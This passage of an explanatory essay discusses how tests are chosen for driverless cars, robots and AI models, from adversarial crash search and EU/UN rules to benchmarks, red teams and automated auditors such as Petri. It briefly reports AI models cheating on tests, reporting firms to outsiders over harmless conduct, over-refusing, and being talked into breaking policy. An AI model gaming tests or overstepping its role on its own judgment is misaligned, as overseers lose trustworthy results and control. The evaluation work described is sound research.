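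More realistic tests find fewer crashes. CAT, an earlier program, caused crashes in 95% of runs with the replayed car and 30% with the trained driver, but its score for unnatural behaviour was about six times as high as SAGE's when SAGE was set to full emphasis on danger.

A natural-looking path may still be very rare. SAGE's paths matched the mix of speeds in recorded driving less closely than several other programs' paths did, and Nie and colleagues think SAGE finds coherent behaviour that seldom occurs. Their realism scores don't measure how often a path would occur on real roads, so the scores aren't enough to convert the 28% into crashes per mile.

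### Crashes that a careful driver would avoid

A natural manoeuvre can also lead to a crash that nobody could prevent, as when a car pulls out two metres ahead. Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, attribute a crash to the tested car only if a careful and competent driver would have avoided it. They take this standard from a United Nations regulation on automated lane-keeping. To apply it, they keep the other car's path fixed and replay the encounter with a model of the careful driver controlling the tested car's speed. If the model crashes too, the crash doesn't count against the tested car.

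They used this rule to compare their program, CARS, with three others. The table also shows how much of the time the attacking car exceeded physical limits on acceleration or on how quickly acceleration can change.

| Program | Crashes a careful driver would have avoided | Time with infeasible motion |
|---|---|---|
| STRIVE | 7.3% | 36.4% |
| Bezier-CAT | 21.1% | 73.1% |
| SafeSim | 44.8% | 12.9% |
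| CARS | 88.7% | 0.04% |

So if STRIVE found 100 crashes, only about seven would be evidence of a fault in the tested car. An inspector who showed a city all 100 would mostly be showing it crashes caused by bad luck or impossible driving.

The result also depends on the model of a careful driver. The share for CARS was 80% with a Japanese model and 97% with a set of safe-distance rules. All three standards attributed 74% of the crashes to the tested car, and only 2% were unavoidable under all three.

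The careful driver in the main model can brake but not steer, so the method may excuse a car that should have swerved. That could partly explain why the share fell to 57.5% at roundabouts, where braking resolves fewer conflicts. The study also covered only vehicles, with one attacker at a time. A delivery robot would need a different standard, since nobody has much experience of what a careful and competent one does when a cyclist comes along the pavement.

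Autoware can be responsible in this sense for a crash even if the other driver broke the law. It often had the right of way at roundabouts and did not slow down for aggressive drivers until they were already in its path. Liu and colleagues find this understandable but think Autoware should have been more cautious. Under the careful-driver rule, such a crash counts against Autoware if braking earlier would have prevented it.

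### Finding more than one weakness

A search that is rewarded for every failure can keep earning rewards by returning to the first weakness it finds. For the delivery robot, it could fill an archive with thousands of clips of the same crossing under slightly different clouds.

In *DiCriTest*, Chu, Yue and colleagues (2025) try to prevent this by dividing the possible situations into regions and counting the tests and failures in each. Their program begins by making small changes to situations where such changes strongly affect how well the agent does. When the share of failures in recent tests falls below a threshold, it moves to untested regions. In the setting they preferred, it chooses an untested neighbour of a dangerous region 80% of the time and any untested region otherwise. It stops after a fixed number of tests, from 600 in a driving simulator to 100,000 for an aircraft system.

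With the same number of tests, DiCriTest found 172% more failures than random testing in the aircraft task, 114% more in a task where several agents share a space, and 37% more with a two-legged walker. It also beat an earlier search program, MDPFuzz, by an average of 56% over five tasks. That average includes a gain of 183% on one driving task, while the other four gains average 24%.

These gains are far smaller than the 3,100-fold improvement for the humanoid, probably because the failures were much easier to find. Search is most useful when random testing would find almost nothing. In the aircraft task, DiCriTest found 973 failures in 100,000 tests, which implies that random testing found about 358, or one in 280 tests.

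Random testing scored higher on variety in two of the three tasks where Chu and colleagues tried it. In the aircraft task, it covered 303 regions, compared with 135 for DiCriTest and 98 for MDPFuzz. If these are regions containing failures, as their description suggests, random testing found far fewer failures but in more than twice as many regions as either other method. An engineer who wants a list of different problems might then prefer random tests, at least when failures are this common.

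Variety is also a goal in tests of general-purpose robots, which people instruct in ordinary language. A robot might succeed when asked to put the carrot on the plate but fail when told that the orange vegetable belongs on the dish. *Embodied Red Teaming for Auditing Robotic Foundation Models* (2024) gives a language model a description of the task and images of the robot's surroundings, and has it write instructions likely to make the robot fail. The instructions must fit the scene, be possible to carry out, challenge the robot and differ from one another. If they didn't have to be possible, a program could easily find failures by asking for a cup that isn't there.

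*Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (2026) starts with a task the robot can do, keeps the instruction fixed, and changes the surroundings, such as the positions of the objects and the camera. The program groups the environments it tries by how the robot's policy represents them internally. The search earns credit only when the robot fails more often than it did in similar earlier environments, so finding the same weakness again earns little. The search gives priority to feasible environments near the limit of the robot's abilities, because an environment where the robot fails every time may be impossible.

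### When the search finds nothing

If a search finds no failures, the agent may be safe or the search may be weak. Uesato and colleagues also tried a simple search that replayed the starting positions from which each humanoid had fallen in training. The search found no failures for one of the five humanoids, although that humanoid still fell from other positions. The humanoid had apparently learned to handle the positions it had practised.

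An assessor can measure the strength of a search by planting faults in copies of the agent and counting how many the search finds. Suppose the assessor thinks there is a 50% chance that the agent has a serious fault. If the search finds nine out of ten faults of that kind, finding none in the agent lowers this probability to 9%. If the search finds only one in ten, the probability falls only to 47%. Planted faults may be easier to find than real ones, though, because the person who plants them has to think of them first.

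Small demonstrations are weak evidence for the same reason. Liu and colleagues tested a Tesla with Full Self-Driving on a track, using a dummy car and a dummy child, and the Tesla passed all ten cases. They meant only to show that the test works on a commercial car. Even if the cases had been a random sample, ten successes would fit a failure rate of up to 26%.

Simulators can also hide failures. In the tests of Autoware, the researchers gave the software the exact positions of the other road users, so it didn't have to detect them with its sensors. A search of this kind can't reveal that a car brakes well for the pedestrians it detects but often fails to detect them. It would also have missed the Cruise car's failure to detect the woman underneath it. Neither these tests nor those in 2023 included bad weather.

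Other simulator errors create failures that would not happen on a road, such as when the simulated drivers are more reckless than real ones. Matching the overall crash rate helps, but it doesn't guarantee that each kind of encounter is as common as in real traffic. If one kind is twice as common in the simulator as on the road, the weighted estimate will count its crashes twice. Testers can check a surprising failure by recreating it on a track, as long as the car has to use its own sensors.

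### What to show with the failures

A reel of failures should greatly reduce a viewer's trust in the agent in the situations shown, but reduce their overall trust only in proportion to how often those situations come up. Someone who watches the assessor's 100 runs should expect the delivery robot to run the red light half the time at the rare crossing and to do well nearly everywhere else. The experiments with robot videos suggest that viewers are unlikely to make this distinction unaided, especially if the reel ends with the failures.

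A useful caption for the assessor's reel would be: "We tested the robot 100 times, 50 of them at a kind of crossing that makes up one in 1,000 of its usual situations. It ran the red light 25 times and made no other mistakes." The assessor could then show one failure clip instead of 25. The other 24 would mainly show that the fault is common at that crossing, which viewers would already know from the caption. If the reel came from a simulator, the caption should also state how realistic the other road users were and whether a careful driver or a well-designed robot could have avoided the failure.

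Viewers can also use the caption to work out the risk for their own streets. In a town where the bad crossing makes up 5% of situations, each failure has a weight of 0.1 instead of 0.002, and the estimated failure rate is 2.5%. On a campus without such crossings, the weight is zero. The campus still has only the 50 clean runs in ordinary situations, which rule out only failure rates above about 6%, so it needs other evidence before letting the robot in.

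Once the developer fixes a bug, a clip of the failure shows an agent that no longer exists, and viewers should know this. The developer may also have trained the agent on the failures that a search found, which can make it look safer in the next search than it is elsewhere. Nie and colleagues trained driving agents on scenarios from three programs and tested each agent on scenarios from all three. On each program's scenarios, the agent trained with that program crashed least, although some differences were small. The agent trained with CAT crashed in 30% of CAT's scenarios but in 39% of those from a simpler rule-based program, where the agent trained with that program crashed in 29%. A city that wants to know whether a repaired robot is safe should therefore include in its tests a search that the developer has not used for training.

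## Letting the person who must be convinced pick the tests

A city that worries about developers training for known tests can pick the tests itself. If it names a junction only after the developer has delivered the software, the developer can't rehearse there or show the best of 50 attempts. The city also knows how it chose the junction, so nobody else has to disclose the selection rule.

But the city has to know where to look. Suppose a resident lives beside one of the rare crossings where the invented delivery robot runs the red light half the time. If the resident asks to watch the robot cross there ten times, they have a 99.9% chance of seeing at least one failure. An official who has never heard of such crossings and asks to watch ten ordinary ones will see no failures. The resident can choose the right test without technical knowledge, because the robot will be used on their own street.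 An official who approves the robot for a whole country has to think of situations that few people have encountered.

The choice also has to be hard to predict. If officials always test robots at the junction outside city hall, a developer can train its robots more on that junction, as Tesla reportedly did for the roads that well-known video makers drive on.

### Inventing examples to test a rule

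People might judge an agent better if they had to work out for themselves what it could do. Hurley and colleagues tested this with 55 adults and a simple grid game. A robot wins if it reaches a goal within 30 steps without coming within one space of any stationary opponent. Participants saw a map and a set of rules for the robot's movements, written in signal temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must happen and when. They had to decide whether every route the rules allowed would win. Each person judged ten sets of rules and earned $15 plus $2 for each correct answer.

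A control group only read the rules. Before answering, two other groups had to draw routes that obeyed the rules, either three winning routes to approve the rules or one losing route to reject them. In one of these groups, a program checked whether each route obeyed the rules.

| Group | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Read the rules only | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drew routes | 66% | 36 minutes |
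| Drew routes, with a program checking them | 67% | 40 minutes |

All three groups did better than the 50% expected from guessing, but the differences between them were not significant. In an earlier experiment with a similar task, by Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), 62 people averaged 45%.

The experiment could have missed a modest benefit. Hurley and colleagues excluded eight people who gave up and analysed four others separately because they had to think aloud, which left 13 to 15 people in each group. With groups this small and the reported spread of scores, the results are consistent with the checking program doing anything from lowering scores by about 6 percentage points to raising them by about 16. People using the program could also give up on a question after three failed attempts to draw a route, and the researchers counted those answers as wrong. This happened on eight of 160 questions,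 so it lowered the group's score by at most five percentage points.

Drawing routes may have helped so little because three winning routes are little evidence that every allowed route wins. If a tenth of the allowed routes lose, someone who tries three at random has a 73% chance of seeing only wins. People who wrongly approved a set of rules were more likely to have drawn routes that obeyed the rules than people who correctly rejected a set, so their mistake was about the routes they hadn't drawn. Hurley and colleagues suspect that drawing routes focused people's attention on a small part of what the rules allowed. One participant instead imagined that the robot wanted to get caught and checked whether the rules would stop it, which is a better way to look for a losing route.

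These participants read rules rather than watching a learned agent, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about people who choose test drives or clips. Hurley and colleagues also chose a precise definition of success for the game so that they could mark the answers. They expect vaguer wishes, such as wanting a robot to watch out for cyclists, to be harder to check.

Hurley and colleagues suggest that machines could supply the edge cases, meaning situations where an agent meets its requirements but does something people don't want. Signal temporal logic can measure how narrowly a route satisfies a rule, so a program could generate a varied set of routes that only just comply and show them to a person. This would probably help when a rule is slightly too loose, but it would be less useful when a rule leaves something out, as with the delivery robot that stops close enough to the kerb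 but blocks a wheelchair ramp. They also propose testing whether people who look for loopholes professionally, such as lawyers and forensic accountants, do better than logicians.

### Asking for particular clips

A person can also pick from runs that an agent has already made. Amitai, Amir and Avni (2025), in *ASQ-IT*, built a program that lets people request clips through drop-down menus. They tried it on a simulated car on a four-lane highway. It works as follows:

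1. The agent drives in a simulator, and the program saves the recordings.
2. An expert defines terms such as "lane 1" and "behind a car", and the program labels every moment with the terms that apply.
3. A user chooses how the clip should start and end, and can add a condition for the part in between, such as staying behind a car throughout.
4. The program translates the request into temporal logic, reads through the recording until it reaches the end of a match, and then reads backwards to find the start.
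5. The user sees up to four matching clips, picked at random, and can ask for more.

Users can make 30,000 different requests from the menus without reading the kind of formula that many of Hurley and colleagues' participants failed to understand. In a test with 40 people recruited online, users matched clips, requests and descriptions correctly about 90% of the time on four of six multiple-choice questions, and did better than chance on the other two. Most mistakes came from confusing "behind" with "in front of" or from ignoring the condition for the middle of the clip.

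Amitai and colleagues then asked 13 graduate students to find a planted fault. The car drove normally until it was in lane 2 and just above another car on the screen, and from then on it tried to crash. The students watched two clips of the fault and guessed what triggered it. To check their guesses, eight students could request clips, and the other five could watch up to 40 clips chosen by HIGHLIGHTS, the program that picks moments with large gaps between an agent's action values.

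| | Requested clips (8 people) | HIGHLIGHTS clips (5 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Had the right trigger among their first guesses | 2 | 4 |
| Gave exactly the right trigger at the end | 4 | 1 |
| Average number of clips watched while checking | 30 | 47 |

Groups this small could easily differ this much by chance, but the students' comments help explain the result. Those with HIGHLIGHTS clips couldn't request the case that would prove them wrong. One said that even 100 more videos wouldn't help, because they needed to refute an idea and kept seeing the same behaviour. Three of the five dropped the correct trigger for a vaguer one. Students who could request clips were able to check a guess about lane 2 by asking for the same situation in other lanes.

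This kind of choice could find the delivery robot's fault quickly. If a resident asks for clips of the rare crossing and the program picks four of the 100 such clips in the archive, there is a 94% chance that at least one shows a failure. If the program instead draws twenty clips from the whole archive, the chance is about 1%.

A request that specifies how a clip ends can hide failures, though. One student asked for clips that started in lane 3 and ended in lane 1, to see whether the car could make the change or would crash. The interviewer had to explain that the program returns only clips that match the whole request, so failed attempts would not appear. Someone who asks for clips that start with the delivery robot at a red light and end with it on the far pavement will miss every run in which a bus hits it. To see how well an agent copes with a situation, viewers should specify only the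 start.

The expert who writes the menus also limits what people can ask. If the menus have no entry for illuminated advertisements, nobody can request the conditions of the Tallinn crash. Users of the highway program wanted to see emergency vehicles, merging lanes and obstacles, but couldn't request any of them. In early trials, Amitai and colleagues let people type questions freely, but many were too vague to search for, such as a request to see the frog take time before jumping on a log. They suggest that a language model could translate such questions. They also suggest that people watch HIGHLIGHTS clips for a general impression before making requests, which would help those who don't yet know what to ask.

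### Blind tests in seven laboratories

Testers who have the robot in front of them can do more than search old recordings. In *RoboArena*, Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) let testers at seven universities and research institutions choose their own tasks for seven general-purpose robot policies. All the testers used the same type of robot arm on a movable table.

For each test, a central server picks two policies at random and doesn't tell the tester which they are. The tester arranges objects, writes an instruction and runs both policies from starting conditions that are as similar as possible. They score each policy's progress from 0 to 100, say which they preferred and explain why. The tester can choose any task but has to give both policies the same one, so an unusually hard task doesn't put either at a disadvantage.

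Atreya and colleagues collected 612 of these comparisons. Comparisons are usually turned into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, in which policy A beats policy B with probability σ(θ_A − θ_B). Here θ is a policy's ability, and σ is the same S-shaped function as in Lang and colleagues' model of viewers' preferences. The model assumes every comparison is equally informative, which is a poor assumption when testers choose the tasks. If one policy succeeds at a task 80% of the time and the other 40%, only the better one will succeed in 48% of comparisons, and only the worse one in 8%. If the task is so hard that their success rates are 2% and 1%, both will nearly always fail and the tester will learn very little.

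Atreya and colleagues therefore assume that there are several types of task and estimate their properties from the results:

P(A beats B) = Σ ν_t × σ(θ_A + ψ_A,t − τ_t) × (1 − σ(θ_B + ψ_B,t − τ_t)).

For each type of task t, ν_t is how common it is, τ_t is how difficult it is, and ψ allows for a policy being unusually good or bad at it. Each term in the sum is the probability that A succeeds and B fails at a task of that type, weighted by how common the type is.

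To check the ranking from the blind comparisons, the testers also ran the other five policies on every task, which made 4,284 runs in all. The blind comparisons gave a ranking closer to the one from all these runs than a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks and 44 runs per policy did. About 100 comparisons were enough for a good ranking.

The check somewhat favours RoboArena, because the reference ranking comes from tasks its own testers chose. It shows that comparing two policies at a time can recover most of what testers would learn by running all seven, and that 17 fixed tasks poorly predicted performance on hundreds of others. It can't show that roboticists choose the tasks that matter to people who want a robot at home. The method also ranks policies, so a buyer could learn which one is best without learning whether it is good enough.

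Testers often gave two policies the same progress score but still preferred one, for example because it moved faster or more confidently. That may be sensible, but people in the water-bottle experiment gave a robot credit for smooth movement even when it threw away the wrong object. Atreya and colleagues recommend reporting both the preferences and the progress scores.

Under RoboArena's rules, testers who run a comparison also earn a comparison for a policy of their own. This encourages people to test other teams' robots, but it also means that many testers will be competitors. A tester who recognised their own policy by the way it moved could favour it. Atreya and colleagues have not studied how well the system would withstand deliberate manipulation.

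### Who sets the tests for driverless vehicles

RoboArena's testers can choose freely because no decision depends on a pass mark. A government that approves vehicles for sale needs tests that manufacturers will accept as fair, so it usually writes many of them down in advance.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the EU's rules for approving the systems that drive fully automated vehicles. It covers vehicles that work in a fixed area or on a fixed route, and cars that park themselves. It lists a minimum set of traffic scenarios and gives numbers for many of them. For example, on urban and rural roads, a vehicle travelling at up to 60 km/h must avoid a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at up to 5 km/h. If another car cuts in, the vehicle must avoid a collision whenever the time left before impact, at the two cars' current speeds, is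 more than

v/(2β) + ρ + τ/2.

Here v is the difference in speed. For a vehicle whose passengers all wear seat belts, β is a braking rate of 6 m/s², ρ is the 0.1 seconds it takes to start braking, and τ is the 0.3 seconds it takes to reach full braking. If the vehicle is travelling 30 km/h faster than the car that cuts in, the limit is 0.94 seconds, or a gap of about eight metres. The rule applies only if the other car was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand.

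The EU rules adopt the scenarios and parameters for lane changes and for pedestrians crossing a motorway from UN Regulation 157, the earlier international rules for automated lane-keeping. A manufacturer may use values other than those the EU lists if it can justify them and support them with data from vehicles on the road.

The manufacturer also has to devise scenarios for other dangers it could reasonably foresee, and explain how it devised them. The approval authority then spot-checks the manufacturer's evidence. It chooses some of the functions the manufacturer described, tests them on a track, and checks how the vehicle drives on real roads. It can add its own scenarios, and it must test how the vehicle responds to faults and to critical situations, such as objects that are hard to detect. Manufacturers can use simulations as evidence if they show that the simulator is accurate, but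 simulations can't replace the physical tests listed in the regulation.

Most of the evidence therefore comes from the manufacturer, which seems hard to avoid. The regulation suggests a target of one death per ten million hours of operation. To show with 95% confidence that a vehicle meets this target, a tester would need about 30 million hours of driving without a death, or 1,000 vehicles driving day and night for more than three years. A few days on a track can reveal basic failures but can't establish that the vehicle meets the target.

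The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) adds more detailed tests for automated parking. The manufacturer selects the relevant scenarios from a published list, while the authority sets the pass criteria and can demand more scenarios. In one test, an official puts an object in the car's path in up to eight places, such as behind a curve or just beyond the top of a ramp, and the car has to stop. The object represents the smallest pedestrian or other vulnerable road user that the system can detect, as specified by the manufacturer. A system that overlooks toddlers could therefore pass this test with a dummy the size of a ten-year-old. But the regulation also requires the car to avoid all collisions with people in its path, so an official who notices this gap has good grounds to bring a smaller dummy.

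The newest international rules for driverless vehicles rely less on a fixed list of tests. A UN forum approved them on 24 June 2026, according to *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026). The United Nations (2026) sent them to the participating countries on 30 July as draft Regulation 185. They take effect after six months unless more than a fifth of those countries object.

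GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports on the meetings where countries discussed the rules. At these meetings, the co-chair of the drafting group explained that the rules depend more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and monitoring after sale than on strict test methods and pass marks. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

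The authority still runs or orders tests to confirm the manufacturer's evidence. In April 2026, the European Commission proposed an explanation of how to choose them, which GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises. The assessor would select scenarios based on the system's description and the claims in its safety case, and could run some in simulation. A proposal from SAE, an engineering standards organisation, also summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, would let the authority ask for situations missing from the manufacturer's evidence. The assessor could also vary scenarios the manufacturer had already tested, to check that its results were representative.

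SAE's approach makes good use of what each side knows, because the manufacturer has to show its evidence first and the assessor can then look for gaps. But the manufacturer would also supply the additional evidence, under a procedure both sides agreed on. The assessor would therefore need to see every run. Otherwise, the manufacturer could again choose the best of many attempts by repeating a test until the vehicle passed.

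### Tuning to a published list

When the list of tests is published, engineers know what a vehicle must be able to do, competing manufacturers face the same tests, and another laboratory can repeat them. But manufacturers also know exactly where to concentrate their effort. Volkswagen, for example, admitted in 2015 that many of its diesel cars contained software that recognised an official emissions test and reduced emissions during it.

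Developers can tune to a test without cheating. Engineers who know that the test pedestrian walks at 5 km/h will check that speed most carefully, and may not notice that the vehicle does worse when a child runs at 10 km/h. Atreya and colleagues warn that in robotics, too, a measure can stop being useful once people aim for it. They think their approach may be more resistant to this than a fixed test, but not immune. By July 2026, Claru's *RoboArena Dataset Snapshot* (2026) listed 10,783 runs with videos and instructions, so developers can study in some detail what the testers tend to ask for. Outside assessors of the most capable AI models also have to worry about developers learning their tests.

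The usual remedy is to vary the tests at random. An authority could publish a range for each condition, such as a pedestrian's speed, the time of day and the position of parked cars, and draw the exact values only after the manufacturer has delivered the software. Suppose a vehicle passes every test on the published list but fails 20% of the variations. Ten random variations have an 89% chance of exposing at least one failure. If it fails only 1% of them, the chance falls to about 10%. Random variation is therefore much better at catching software fitted to the published tests than at finding rare faults.

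The manufacturer can still prepare by training the vehicle on the whole range. If the range resembles real traffic, this is harmless and even desirable, because the easiest way to pass is then to drive well. But the people who set the range have a lot of influence. If they leave out low sun, for example, the authority can draw 1,000 variations without testing the vehicle in it.

The authority also has to make sure the vehicle it tests is the one people will buy. The EU rules define an identification number for the software relevant to approval, so an official can compare the number in the tested vehicle with the number in cars on the road. If a later update changes how the car drives, the authority should draw new variations, since the manufacturer will have seen the old ones by then.

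Manufacturers may object that random tests are unfair because some draws are harder than others. They have a point when there are few tests. If two vehicles each succeed in 90% of variations and have to pass ten in a row, they will get the same verdict only about 55% of the time. More variations, with a pass mark that allows for a few failures, would make the verdicts more consistent. If several vehicles seek approval at once, the authority can give them all the same draw, as RoboArena's testers give both robots the same task. It should also record the exact conditions of every test, so that a manufacturer whose vehicle fails can reproduce the failure and fix it.

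## Developers, red teams and outside assessors testing the same AI model

A vehicle authority can withhold its tests until the manufacturer has delivered the software, and can refuse approval if the vehicle fails. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, mostly reach the public without such approval. The developer decides when to release a model, usually after its own staff have run a suite of tests and a red team has searched for failures. Sometimes an outside assessor has also tested the model.

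The table shows typical arrangements, though the details vary from one contract to the next.

| | Developer's suite | Red team | Outside assessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the scope | The developer | Usually the developer, in its brief to the team | The developer and the assessor negotiate it |
| Access | Everything | From the public product to versions with fewer safeguards | From the public product to unreleased models and internal records |
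| When testing stops | When the developer is ready to release the model or drop it | When the time or money runs out | On an agreed date |
| Who picks the transcripts people read | The developer's staff and programs | The red team, which reports its worst finds | The assessor, from the records the developer opens |
| Who may publish | The developer | Usually the developer, or the team with its permission | The assessor, often after the developer has made redactions |

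### How the mix of tests moves a score

Developers can run the same test suite on each new version of a model to see whether a change made it better or worse. A red team is less useful for this because it looks for something new each time. But a suite's overall score also depends on how many tests of each kind the developer put in it.

Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues (2026), in *VAmoS Bench*, tested eleven voice agents that answered phone calls about bank cards for an invented bank. A program played the caller in 100 scenarios, and each agent ran each one three times. Thirty scenarios were simple requests, 38 were complex requests with several dependent steps, and 32 were adversarial calls in which the caller pressed the agent to break the bank's rules. The agents correctly handled 65.8% of the simple calls, 52.2% of the complex ones, 73.4% of the adversarial ones, and 63.1% of all calls.

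Adversarial calls were the easiest group for eight of the eleven agents, probably because the right response is often to refuse, while a complex request takes several correct steps in a row. A developer could therefore add adversarial calls to its suite, describe the suite as tougher, and get a higher score.

The mix can also change which agent scores best. The first row of this table uses the benchmark's own mix, and the other rows reweight the same results.

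| Share of simple, complex and adversarial calls | Pipecat | OpenAI Realtime | Gemini 2.5 Native Audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30%, 38%, 32% | 71% | 67% | 64% |
| 80%, 10%, 10% | 70% | 77% | 61% |
| 10%, 80%, 10% | 66% | 58% | 55% |
| 10%, 10%, 80% | 78% | 69% | 78% |

OpenAI Realtime beats Pipecat by seven points if most calls are simple and loses by eight or nine if most are complex or adversarial. A bank that knows its own mix of calls can reweight the results to match, but only if the developer publishes a result for each type of call.

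Results also varied widely between scenarios in the same group. The agents handled all 33 calls correctly in one adversarial scenario, where the caller claimed to be a branch manager. In three others, which tested whether the agents withheld account details from callers who had not proved their identity, they handled only 35% of calls correctly. Whoever writes the adversarial cases can therefore get a score anywhere from 35% to 100% by choosing among these scenarios.

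Developers can also choose which run to report, and scores vary by chance from run to run. One agent's scores differed by as much as 12 percentage points across three runs of the same scenarios, and another's by as much as 17. A company that published only its best run could raise its reported score by several points without improving its agent.

### What a score leaves out

A score reduces each run to a pass or a fail. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* gives the example of two coding agents that both fail a task, one because of a small syntax error and the other because it deleted a whole branch of the code. They get the same score even though nobody would want to use the second agent.

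The paper's main case is a popular 50-task test of customer-service agents for an airline. The researchers examined the results of 13 models, counting a task as passed only if the agent succeeded in all five attempts. Language models read the logs and flagged results that looked wrongly marked, and people then checked each task. Half of the tasks were faulty. Nine had answers that contradicted the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the marking. Removing these tasks raised the average score from 20.8% to 40.0%. This implies that the agents reliably passed fewer than 2% of the faulty tasks, so the original score partly measured the test writers' mistakes.

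Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had about the same score, but the logs also showed that customers who pushed for an exception were about four times as likely to talk GPT-4 Turbo into breaking the airline's policy as they were Gemini 2.5 Flash. Only some of the tasks included a pushy customer. An airline with many such customers would have learned more from those tasks than from the average score across all tasks.

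Scores can also be too high. Hamin and Edelman, of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, used a program to search the center's past transcripts for cheating, defined as a model exploiting a gap between what a test was supposed to measure and how it worked. In one cybersecurity test, the model succeeded by cheating in 4.8% of the logs. In the other two tests they report, the figure was 0.3% or less. These are lower bounds, since the search may have missed some cases.

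### Choosing which transcripts people read

Reading transcripts can reveal these problems, but somebody has to choose which ones to read. *Log analysis* recommends first deciding why they are being read. If the aim is to find out whether an agent ever deletes a database, the program that flags transcripts should err toward flagging too many, because people can easily dismiss a few false alarms, but a missed case could be a disaster. If the aim is to find out how often something happens, the program has to avoid both false alarms and missed cases.

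*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* suggests reading some transcripts from each score category, some that barely passed or failed, and some from tasks where repeated attempts gave very different scores. The last group is especially useful if a developer reports only an average. An agent that always succeeds at half its tasks and always fails at the rest has the same average as one that succeeds half the time at every task, but a buyer could safely give the first agent the tasks it always completes.

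Readers can check how much the flagging program misses by also reading a random sample of the transcripts it did not flag. Suppose it flags 100 of 10,000 transcripts, and people find real problems in 60 of them. They then read 300 of the other 9,900 at random and find no problems. The 95% upper bound on the share of unflagged transcripts with problems is 1%, or 99 transcripts, so even after this check, the program may have missed more problems than it found.

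The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, lets officials do some of this reading. Developers of the most capable models agree to give the EU's AI Office at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the office can ask for more. Five clean samples rule out only failure rates above 45%, so they are not much use for estimating a rate. But they let an official see what the test was like, and the developer can't select the most flattering ones.

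### Automated auditors

Programs now write and run many of the tests too. Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, works roughly as follows:

1. A person writes a seed, which is a short description of a situation to explore, such as an assistant finding signs of fraud in its employer's files.
2. A language model called the auditor plans the scene, plays the user, and makes up the results of any tools the tested model tries to use.
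3. The auditor adapts to the tested model's replies, and can return to an earlier point and try something else.
4. Another language model, the judge, scores the transcript for signs of trouble, such as deception.
5. People read the transcripts with the most worrying scores.

A person picks the subject, the auditor picks the states, and the judge picks what people read. In Anthropic's first trial, with 111 seeds and 14 models, some models tried to report a company to outsiders even when the supposed wrongdoing was harmless, such as putting sugar in sweets. Someone who had written seeds only about serious fraud might have admired this tendency.

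Like a program that searches for car crashes, Petri searches for problems, so the share of its transcripts that contain one isn't a failure rate. Bloom, another of Anthropic's tools, starts with a description of one behaviour and generates many scenarios to measure how often it occurs. The resulting rate applies only to those scenarios. Adjusting it to estimate the rate in ordinary use is hard, because nobody has data on how often conversations about fraud, for example, take place.

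*Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) combines scenarios from both tools with handwritten ones in a suite of 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviours. People reviewed every machine-made scenario before it went into the suite. Of the 24 models tested, the best handled 90% of the scenarios well and the weakest 43%.

The mix of scenarios also affects the scores. Resistance to manipulation by hostile users was a weakness across all the model families, but only 75 of the 904 scenarios (8%) tested it. Another 239 tested whether the models themselves manipulate people. Giving the suite's six categories equal weight would double the influence of the hostile-user scenarios and probably lower many scores.

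The judge in this suite was Claude Opus 4.5. Petrova and Burden had 50 people check it on 50 transcripts, and its scores out of five were within one point of their average in 84% of cases. But the judge and the people rarely identified the same specific failures. A judge like this is probably good enough to choose which transcripts people should read, but people should read those transcripts and not just the judge's explanations.

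### Red teams against developer curation

Developers have good reasons to choose many of the tests. They know the model best, and they can test for dangerous abilities without publishing instructions. They can also make sure the suite covers ordinary work. If every test were an attack, a model could score very well by refusing everything, and nobody would notice that it had become useless.

But a developer can only write tests for problems it has thought of. A red team can follow up an odd reply and reach behavior no one had planned to test. Outsiders may be better at this than the developer's own staff. Petrova and Burden cite earlier work which found that in-house red teams tend to focus on the developer's categories of harm instead of those that users might name.

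When a developer hires a red team, the developer still partly chooses the test states. It picks the team, writes the brief, supplies a particular version of the model, sets the number of weeks and often decides what becomes public. If the brief covers only biology and cybersecurity, the red team won't find out that the model gives terrible advice to people in debt. Its report then contains the worst runs from the range of situations the developer set.

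This objection weakens a clean report more than a bad one. The developer doesn't control what the red team finds within the brief, so a serious failure there is strong evidence against the model, just as it is when a robot fails on a route its maker chose. If the red team finds nothing, that may be because the brief didn't cover the model's weaknesses.

Developers can also choose which red teams to mention after seeing their reports. Suppose a model has a serious fault, and each of four teams independently has a 50% chance of missing it. A developer that hires all four has a 94% chance of getting at least one clean report, and can then mention only the clean ones. Publicly naming the teams before they start would largely prevent this, because readers would ask about the missing reports.

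As with any search for failures, it would also help to publish how long the red team searched and whether the developer has since trained the model on what the team found.

### Two developers test each other

In June and July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own safety tests on the other's models, so neither could choose the tests its own models faced. Both companies relaxed some of their outer safeguards for the exercise and published the results in August.

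Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 model behaved about as well as its own Claude models or better, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that the Claude models refused up to 70% of the questions in some tests of factual accuracy. OpenAI's reasoning models refused far fewer but gave more wrong answers. Which company's models did better on those questions depends on how heavily wrong answers are penalized compared with refusals, and the company that writes the test decides that.

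Developers have probably used their own tests to improve their models, which gives those models an advantage on them. o3's good result on Anthropic's tests is therefore more convincing than the same result on OpenAI's tests would have been. GPT-4o's poor result is a little less damning for the same reason, although it is hard to explain helping with misuse as just a difference in how the two companies prefer their models to behave.

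A competitor has the skill to find faults and a commercial reason to look for them. But each company knows the other is testing its models at the same time, which may encourage both to be polite. The exercise covered models that were already public, so it came too late to influence their release.

### Outside assessors in the building

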